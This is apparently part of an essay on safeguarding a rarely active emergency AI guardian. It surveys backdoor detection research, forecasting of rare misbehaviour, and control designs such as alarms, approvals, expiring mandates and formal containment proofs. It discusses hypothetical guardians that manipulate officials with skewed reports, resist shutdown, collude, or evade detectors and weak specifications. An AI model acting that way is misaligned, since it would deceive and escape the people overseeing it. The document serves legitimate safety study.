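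Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the behaviour into their models, so their experiments are evidence that training may fail to remove such a pattern, not that it arises by itself. *Conditional misalignment* describes models that did learn incidentally, from their training data, to misbehave in certain contexts. Common remedies suppressed the misbehaviour in general but left it in those contexts. Trainers could unintentionally give a guardian a similar fault if they corrected every bad response they saw in drills and so taught it to respond well only in drills.

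### Searching a model's internals

If a model's behaviour can't reveal the fault before an emergency, its internal activity might. MacDiarmid and colleagues proposed a simple method in 2024, which *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) rebuilt to compare with newer ones. The method uses 50 yes/no questions that distinguish aligned behaviour from misbehaviour without mentioning any trigger. The researchers average the model's internal activity for each kind of answer and subtract one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, and activity far along it suggests that the model is about to misbehave. Designers must be able to describe misbehaviour in advance well enough to write the questions.

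Haselhorst and colleagues tried to avoid that assumption. They take the suspect model and a public model that they trust, and proceed in three steps:

1. They train the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. They give both models a wider range of prompts, in 518 groups of ten.
3. They rank the groups by how much the two models' activity still differs.

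Ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the rare condition, so the trusted model learns the suspect model's everyday processing but not its hidden behaviour. If the two models still differ greatly on a subject, the suspect model does something unusual there.

One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average, and prompts that expressed obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7. From these scores, an auditor who knew nothing about the trigger could have worked out roughly what it was. In the eight models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested with deliberately installed triggers, prompts containing the trigger itself differed from the average by 7 to 205 standard deviations. The method was weaker on two Chinese models suspected of political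 censorship. On one, DeepSeek-7B, politically sensitive prompts scored less than one standard deviation above the average.

These results are encouraging, but all the models were small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method needs full access to the suspect model's internals. It also works poorly for arbitrary triggers, such as a password, because no ordinary prompt comes close to them. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to evade detection, its hidden behaviour became much less reliable, but they tried this with only one trigger. They warn that a clean result does not prove that nothing is hidden.

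An emergency guardian is harder to assess because it is supposed to behave differently under a rare condition. Even a sound guardian should show unusual activity when the input describes an engineered pandemic. A large difference from the trusted model on such inputs would confirm that the guardian has some special response to pandemics, but would not show whether the response is a good one. Designers could include drills in the trusted model's training so that it also learns the expected emergency response. Any difference that remained on realistic outbreaks would then deserve investigation, but nobody has tested this approach.

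### Learning from near misses

The rule of three gives every quiet hour the same weight, whether or not the guardian came close to acting. A record of how close it came contains much more information.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this idea to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once, so they estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces the unwanted behavior and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They found that the highest score among n prompts tends to rise linearly with ln n. By fitting a line to the ten highest scores in a small test, they can forecast the highest score, and therefore the highest p, in a much larger set of prompts.

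In tests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response to any prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high because it gives developers false confidence. The researchers also forecast how often models would choose answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The predicted highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 in the cases where developers most need a forecast, when no prompt in the small test had made the model prefer the bad answer.

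The pandemic guardian could apply the same reasoning to its CUSUM total. Suppose its designers raise the threshold to 16, which should space false triggers about 1,000 years apart. A decade without a trigger can't confirm that. But if the statistical model is right, the total should climb above 6.9 at most about 88 times in a normal decade, above 9.2 about nine times, and above 11.5 about once. If the log shows this pattern, each further rise of 2.3 in the threshold probably makes false triggers ten times rarer, and the forecast of 1,000 years becomes credible. The forecast still wouldn't account for sudden causes, such as a forged data feed that pushes the total from 2 to 20 in an hour.

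Such a forecast also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and only to larger numbers of the same kind of prompt. Designers could run each drill thousands of times to estimate how often the guardian responds wrongly, then forecast the worst result in a much larger set of similar drills. But if the guardian would misuse the vaccine factories only in a real outbreak, the probability of misuse might be practically zero in every drill, and designers would have no trend to extend.

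## What could make dormancy a guarantee?

A record of inactivity can't show how the pandemic guardian would act in an outbreak, so its designers might instead restrict what it can do. A guardian with no access to the vaccine factories can't misuse them, whatever it has planned. But the same restriction will slow or stop its response to a real outbreak.

How much delay the designers can allow depends on the emergency. Suppose an outbreak becomes impossible to contain 48 hours after it begins. Detection takes 23 hours on average, which leaves 25 hours for authorising, loading, planning and acting. If the guardian needs two hours to plan, and closing airports and alerting hospitals takes eight, 15 hours remain for safeguards.

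Other emergencies leave far less time. An attack on the power grid, for example, could do irreversible damage within an hour, so hourly readings would be useless. If the guardian's detector instead read the grid every ten seconds, with the same signal strength and one false trigger in ten years, CUSUM would need about 35 readings, or six minutes. If planning then took five minutes and disconnecting the threatened equipment took 20, that would leave 29 minutes for safeguards.

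### Alarms and approvals

The designers could limit the guardian to raising an alarm. This would guarantee that the system can't close an airport or start a factory by itself, as long as the alarm is its only connection to the outside. The drawback is that officials would have to judge whether the alarm was genuine, plan the response and carry it out themselves. If they need six hours to meet and agree, and ten to plan, the response is complete 24 hours after the alarm, with one hour to spare.

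An alarm still influences events, since its purpose is to make officials act. A faulty monitoring system could cause officials to close the airports by raising a false alarm, or let an outbreak spread by failing to warn of it. If the system also writes reports, it can sway officials by describing one option in frightening detail and leaving out another.

How likely this is depends partly on what the designers reward. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that optimising an adviser for good results favours manipulating its clients' decisions, but that optimising it for results *given* each possible action need not. Suppose the guardian puts the probability of an outbreak at 4%, and officials act at 5%. If its score counts only lives saved, it may do better by reporting 6%. If the designers instead score its accuracy by the square of the error, a report of r when the true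 probability is p has an expected penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²,

which is smallest when r = p. An honest 4% then scores best. Forecasts of what each response would achieve are harder to score, because the designers only ever see the result of the response that officials choose. Drexler also warns that competition may favour systems whose messages appeal to people for the wrong reasons.

Under human authorisation, the guardian plans and proposes a response, and the health official either approves it by closing the switch or refuses. This guarantees that nothing happens without approval, provided the switch controls every route to the factories and the official can tell a good plan from a bad one. Approval takes six hours, which brings the total to 16 hours.

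An official who approves every request adds delay but no protection, and adding more officials doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each official is unreachable 5% of the time and would wrongly approve a bad request 10% of the time. If any one of three can approve, someone is almost always available, but a bad request that goes to all three gets through 27% of the time. If two particular officials must agree, only 1% of bad requests get through, but at least one of them is unreachable in about 10% of emergencies. These figures assume that the officials judge independently, but they would probably all be reading the same briefing from the guardian.

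In both designs, people have to monitor the machine while it monitors the data. Requiring human authorisation also gives an intruder who wants the factories a new target, because he may be able to bribe whoever controls the switch instead of deceiving the guardian.

### Keeping the powerful part switched off

Designers can store the part that plans and acts, and load it only when a simpler detector finds something suspicious. Until then it is computationally dormant, so it can't plan. This guarantee assumes that nobody can load the program without permission, and that the designers erase its working memory after each drill so it can't carry plans into the next one. The guarantee doesn't cover theft, because a thief could run a stolen copy on other computers.

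If loading takes an hour, the response is complete 11 hours after detection. The larger drawback is that the simple detector does the monitoring, so the system has the same blind spots as any detector cascade.

A stricter version leaves the system unbuilt. Governments would keep the designs, the chips and a list of engineers, and start work only once an emergency arose. Until then, there would be no finished system that people could steal or misuse, or that could resist shutdown. This assumes that there will be time to build the system, and that the engineers and chip factories will survive the early stages of the emergency. If building takes 60 days and infections double every three days, 1,000 infections become about a billion before the system is ready. The engineers would also be under pressure to skip tests.

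This design might suit an asteroid that astronomers expect to strike in ten years. People would still keep watch with existing instruments, such as telescopes, which would need to give years of warning.

### Slow clocks and expiring mandates

A slow clock limits how much the guardian can compute in an hour, so that people have time to follow what it is doing. The limit holds only if the guardian can't change its clock or use other computers. Even if the limit holds, a slow planner can still find a dangerous plan.

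If the clock runs k times slower than normal, planning takes 2k hours instead of two. Acting still takes eight, so the designers need

2k + 8 ≤ 25,

which gives a slowdown of at most 8.5 times. For the attack on the grid, the same calculation in minutes is 5k + 20 ≤ 54, and the limit is 6.8. A guardian slowed eightfold would finish an hour before the deadline in the pandemic and six minutes too late in the attack.

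Running the system slowly is less of a safeguard during a long wait, because at one-eighth speed it still does 15 months of full-speed computation in ten years. A slow system can also fall behind its data. If it needs ten minutes at full speed to interpret an hour of hospital records, it needs 80 minutes at one-eighth speed, and its backlog grows every hour. The designers would then have to use a faster, simpler detector to monitor the records.

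Designers can limit how long the guardian's task lasts instead of slowing the guardian. Drexler recommends thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services that perform tasks, not as one agent with lasting goals. He argues that systems with bounded goals could together provide a comprehensive range of services, and that a system can have broad knowledge of the world while its task stays narrow. This would help a guardian that needs such knowledge to recognise unfamiliar threats.

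On this approach, the guardian might have a mandate to watch for 30 days and then shut down unless officials issued a new mandate. Its score would depend only on those 30 days. In section six, a minimising guardian averted 0.09 catastrophes per year of operation. Over 30 days that comes to 0.09 × 30/365, or about 0.0074, and the remaining benefit falls to zero as the deadline approaches. A penalty equivalent to 0.01 catastrophes would therefore outweigh any gain from resisting an early shutdown, whereas the penalty had to exceed 4.5 for a guardian that expected 50 more years of service. After day 30 the guardian gains nothing by staying on, so even a small penalty for doing so favours stopping on time.

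This guarantee assumes that the trained system disregards everything after its deadline. Even then, it has no reason to avoid leaving behind a program that runs forever, or helping someone with longer plans in return for help this month. Like the hourly score in section six, a short mandate also discourages preparation. A guardian scored on 30 days has no incentive to order a vaccine that takes 90 days to make, unless its designers give it credit for progress.

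The mandate adds no delay while it is in force, but if it has lapsed when the outbreak begins, officials need six hours to issue a new one. An outbreak that lasts two months would also span two renewals. The people who renew the mandate, about 120 times a decade, are responsible for watching the guardian. If they start signing without checking, the mandate becomes permanent in practice.

### Dividing the work

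One night-watchman variant in section one assigns deciding, verifying and acting to separate systems. The guarantee is that no system can intervene alone, and it assumes that the systems don't fail together. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), if two redundant components fail independently, each with a probability of at most 1/n, the probability that both fail is at most 1/n². If the deciding system proposes a wrong intervention in 1% of its decisions and the verifying system misses 1% of those, one decision in 10,000 leads to a wrong intervention.

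If something such as a forged data feed misleads both systems at once one time in 1,000, the rate rises to about 11 in 10,000. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate an upper limit on the probability that an agent breaks a rule, however its components' failures are related. Here, the limit without assuming independence is 1%, because the two systems can't fail together more often than either one fails. The second system therefore strengthens the guarantee only if there is evidence that it fails at different times from the first.

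Designers could make joint failures rarer by building the two systems differently. Forethought sees a trade-off in doing this for its nightwatchmen. If they are identical, one bug could affect them all, but every additional design raises the chance that at least one is flawed. A single flawed nightwatchman could let its star system destroy others. The trade-off is less severe when one system checks another, because a wrong intervention happens only if both fail. However, the check also means that more emergencies are missed. If each system wrongly blocks 5% of the interventions that are needed, about 10% of real emergencies get no response.

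The systems might also cooperate against their designers. Drexler argues that collusion between superintelligent *oracles*, systems that only answer questions, is fragile and easy for designers to avoid. His claim is more plausible for systems that were trained differently and can't exchange messages than for three copies of one model.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes other ways to divide the work. One system could guard against biological threats, another could stop the release of unsafe AI, and a third could negotiate between countries. Or a Chinese watchman could oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw everybody else. If the American watchman tried to prevent an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese one tried to stop the intervention, somebody would have to settle the dispute, perhaps within hours.

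If verification takes as long as planning, this design needs 12 hours in the pandemic. The verifying system also needs its own access to the hospital data. If it reads only the deciding system's summary, it can check that the proposed response is within the guardian's remit, but not that an outbreak exists. A second system would therefore be reading people's records.

### What a proof can cover

A formal proof shows that a property holds in every case its assumptions allow, including untested ones. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that powerful AI needs such guarantees, and draw a comparison with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but with better theory the failure rate eventually fell below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is weaker for a guardian whose opponents adapt.

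The easiest proofs concern the connection between the AI and the outside world. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) assumes that the AI could output anything, and proves that the software around it will block every forbidden action whatever the AI outputs. For the pandemic guardian, the possible outputs might be "do nothing", "raise the alarm" and "request vaccine", with a rule that vaccine production starts only after an official approves. The proof would hold for a guardian of any intelligence, even a hostile one, because it assumes nothing about how the guardian chooses.

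Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small software framework for AI agents, with an interface that allows four types of action. They proved that an agent can read files only in its assigned folder, use only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. The checking program took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the software.

The proof assumes that every effect passes through the checked interface. A hardware fault or a flaw in the operating system could open another route. Moon and Varshney mention a Linux flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. In August 2026, an incident report by OpenAI and an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showed that the isolation assumed in some AI tests was incomplete. All the designs that depend on a single alarm, switch or clock make a similar assumption.

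The proof also depends on the rule being correct. Moon and Varshney had AI models write the formal specifications, and in some runs the model left a field empty. The rule about that field was then automatically true, and the specification passed all three quality checks. A rule restricting "factory orders" could fail the same way if the guardian's software recorded its orders under another name.

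Even a correct proof would not establish that the guardian's alarms are honest, because Moon and Varshney place truthfulness and manipulation outside the method's scope. Their guarantee is strongest when the list of permitted actions is short, and it means very little if one of those actions is "run any program". However, a short list may not include the best response to an emergency that nobody foresaw.

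Proving what will happen in the world is harder. The approach that Dalrymple and colleagues call "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts: a mathematical world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. The result may be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or an upper limit ε on the probability that it won't. Either holds only relative to the world model, so the real probability of a violation is limited by

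P(violation) ≤ ε + P(the world model is wrong).

If the proof bounds the risk at one in a million but the designers are only 99% sure of their model, they can claim only that the risk is at most about 1%. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend models that err on the side of predicting too much harm. They also require the model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. For a pandemic, the model would have to include how millions of frightened people behave.

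Learning the model from data doesn't easily solve this for rare events. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes ProbGuard, a tool that monitors an agent, estimates how likely it is to move from each state to the next, and warns when the agent may be heading for an unsafe state. Ten quiet years would give such a tool no data on the states that occur only in an outbreak. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act and build a symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse, but an emergency guardian rarely acts, so it would have almost no chance to refine its model this way.

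Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on such guarantees through its Safeguarded AI programme. Its original aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled a phase that would have developed specialised AI for this purpose. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan as of May 2026, Ammann says that £18 million has moved from that phase to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

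The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where proofs have already worked. Ammann cites an earlier American project in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a manned helicopter. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections over the open internet. A guardian could use such a firewall to protect the link between the official's switch and the factories.

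Better disease models would help the guardian more, but Ammann is more cautious about them. She suggests that in sciences such as epidemiology, verifiers may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness. A proof might then show only that a disease model doesn't contradict itself, not that the next pathogen will behave as the model predicts.

One type of specification in Ammann's plan, an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, fits an emergency-only AI well. It rules out nearly every risky intervention on a quiet day, when doing nothing is almost harmless, but allows much more in an outbreak, when doing nothing could kill millions. However, doing nothing always satisfies the limit, so even a disconnected system would meet it. To guarantee a rescue as well, the designers need a further specification, such as "if an outbreak begins, an effective response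 will be in place within 48 hours, with a probability of at least 95%". Proving this requires an accurate model of outbreaks, which isn't needed to prove that the guardian can't start a factory alone.

Proofs prepared in advance add no delay in an emergency. A new plan needs a new proof, which is usually much slower to find than to check. The search would have 15 hours in the pandemic or 29 minutes in the attack on the grid. If the search failed, the guardian would have to use a prepared response or do nothing. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects that people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions, so they would have to examine those.

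Forethought's whole proposal depends on such guarantees. Forethought expects developers will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits, but it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code. A proof about a switch would not be enough, because the code forbids creating astronomical suffering, and somebody would have to define suffering precisely enough for a verifier to check.

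### Which designs meet the deadline

For the grid attack, suppose officials need 45 minutes to meet and approve a response, and another hour if they have to plan it themselves. Loading a stored system still takes an hour. The times below run from detection to the end of the response.

| Design | Who or what takes on the watching | Pandemic (25 hours available) | Attack on the grid (54 minutes available) |
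|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | officials, who judge each alarm | 24 hours | 125 minutes: too late |
| Human authorisation | whoever guards the switch | 16 hours | 70 minutes: too late |
| Unloaded until called | a simple detector | 11 hours | 85 minutes: too late |
| Built when needed | people and existing instruments | 60 days: too late | 60 days: too late |
| Clock slowed eightfold | a faster, simpler detector | 24 hours | 60 minutes: too late |
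| Expiring mandate, in force | officials who renew it | 10 hours | 25 minutes |
| Separate deciding, verifying and acting | the verifying system | 12 hours | 30 minutes |
| Limits proved in advance | people who check the rules and assumptions | 10 hours | 25 minutes |

Some of the successes in the pandemic column are narrow. The 23-hour detection delay is an average, and a rough calculation from the CUSUM model suggests that the delay is over 24 hours in more than a third of outbreaks. In those outbreaks, the alarm-only guardian and the slow one would miss the deadline. In about one outbreak in seven, the delay exceeds 32 hours, which also leaves too little time for human authorisation.

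Designers can combine safeguards if the response still finishes in time. A guardian that loads its planner after the alarm, has a second system verify the plan and then waits for an official needs 1 + 2 + 2 + 6 + 8 = 19 hours. If the planner's clock also runs at one-eighth speed, the total is 33 hours, and the outbreak is out of control before the response is complete.

When there is only an hour to act, every design that succeeds lets the machine intervene without asking anyone at the time. People control it beforehand, when they choose the permitted actions, renew the mandate or check the specification. A veto could give them some control during the emergency. The guardian would announce its plan and act after 15 minutes unless an official objected, bringing the total time to 40 minutes. The guarantee would be weaker than with authorisation, because an official who never received the message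 would count as having agreed.
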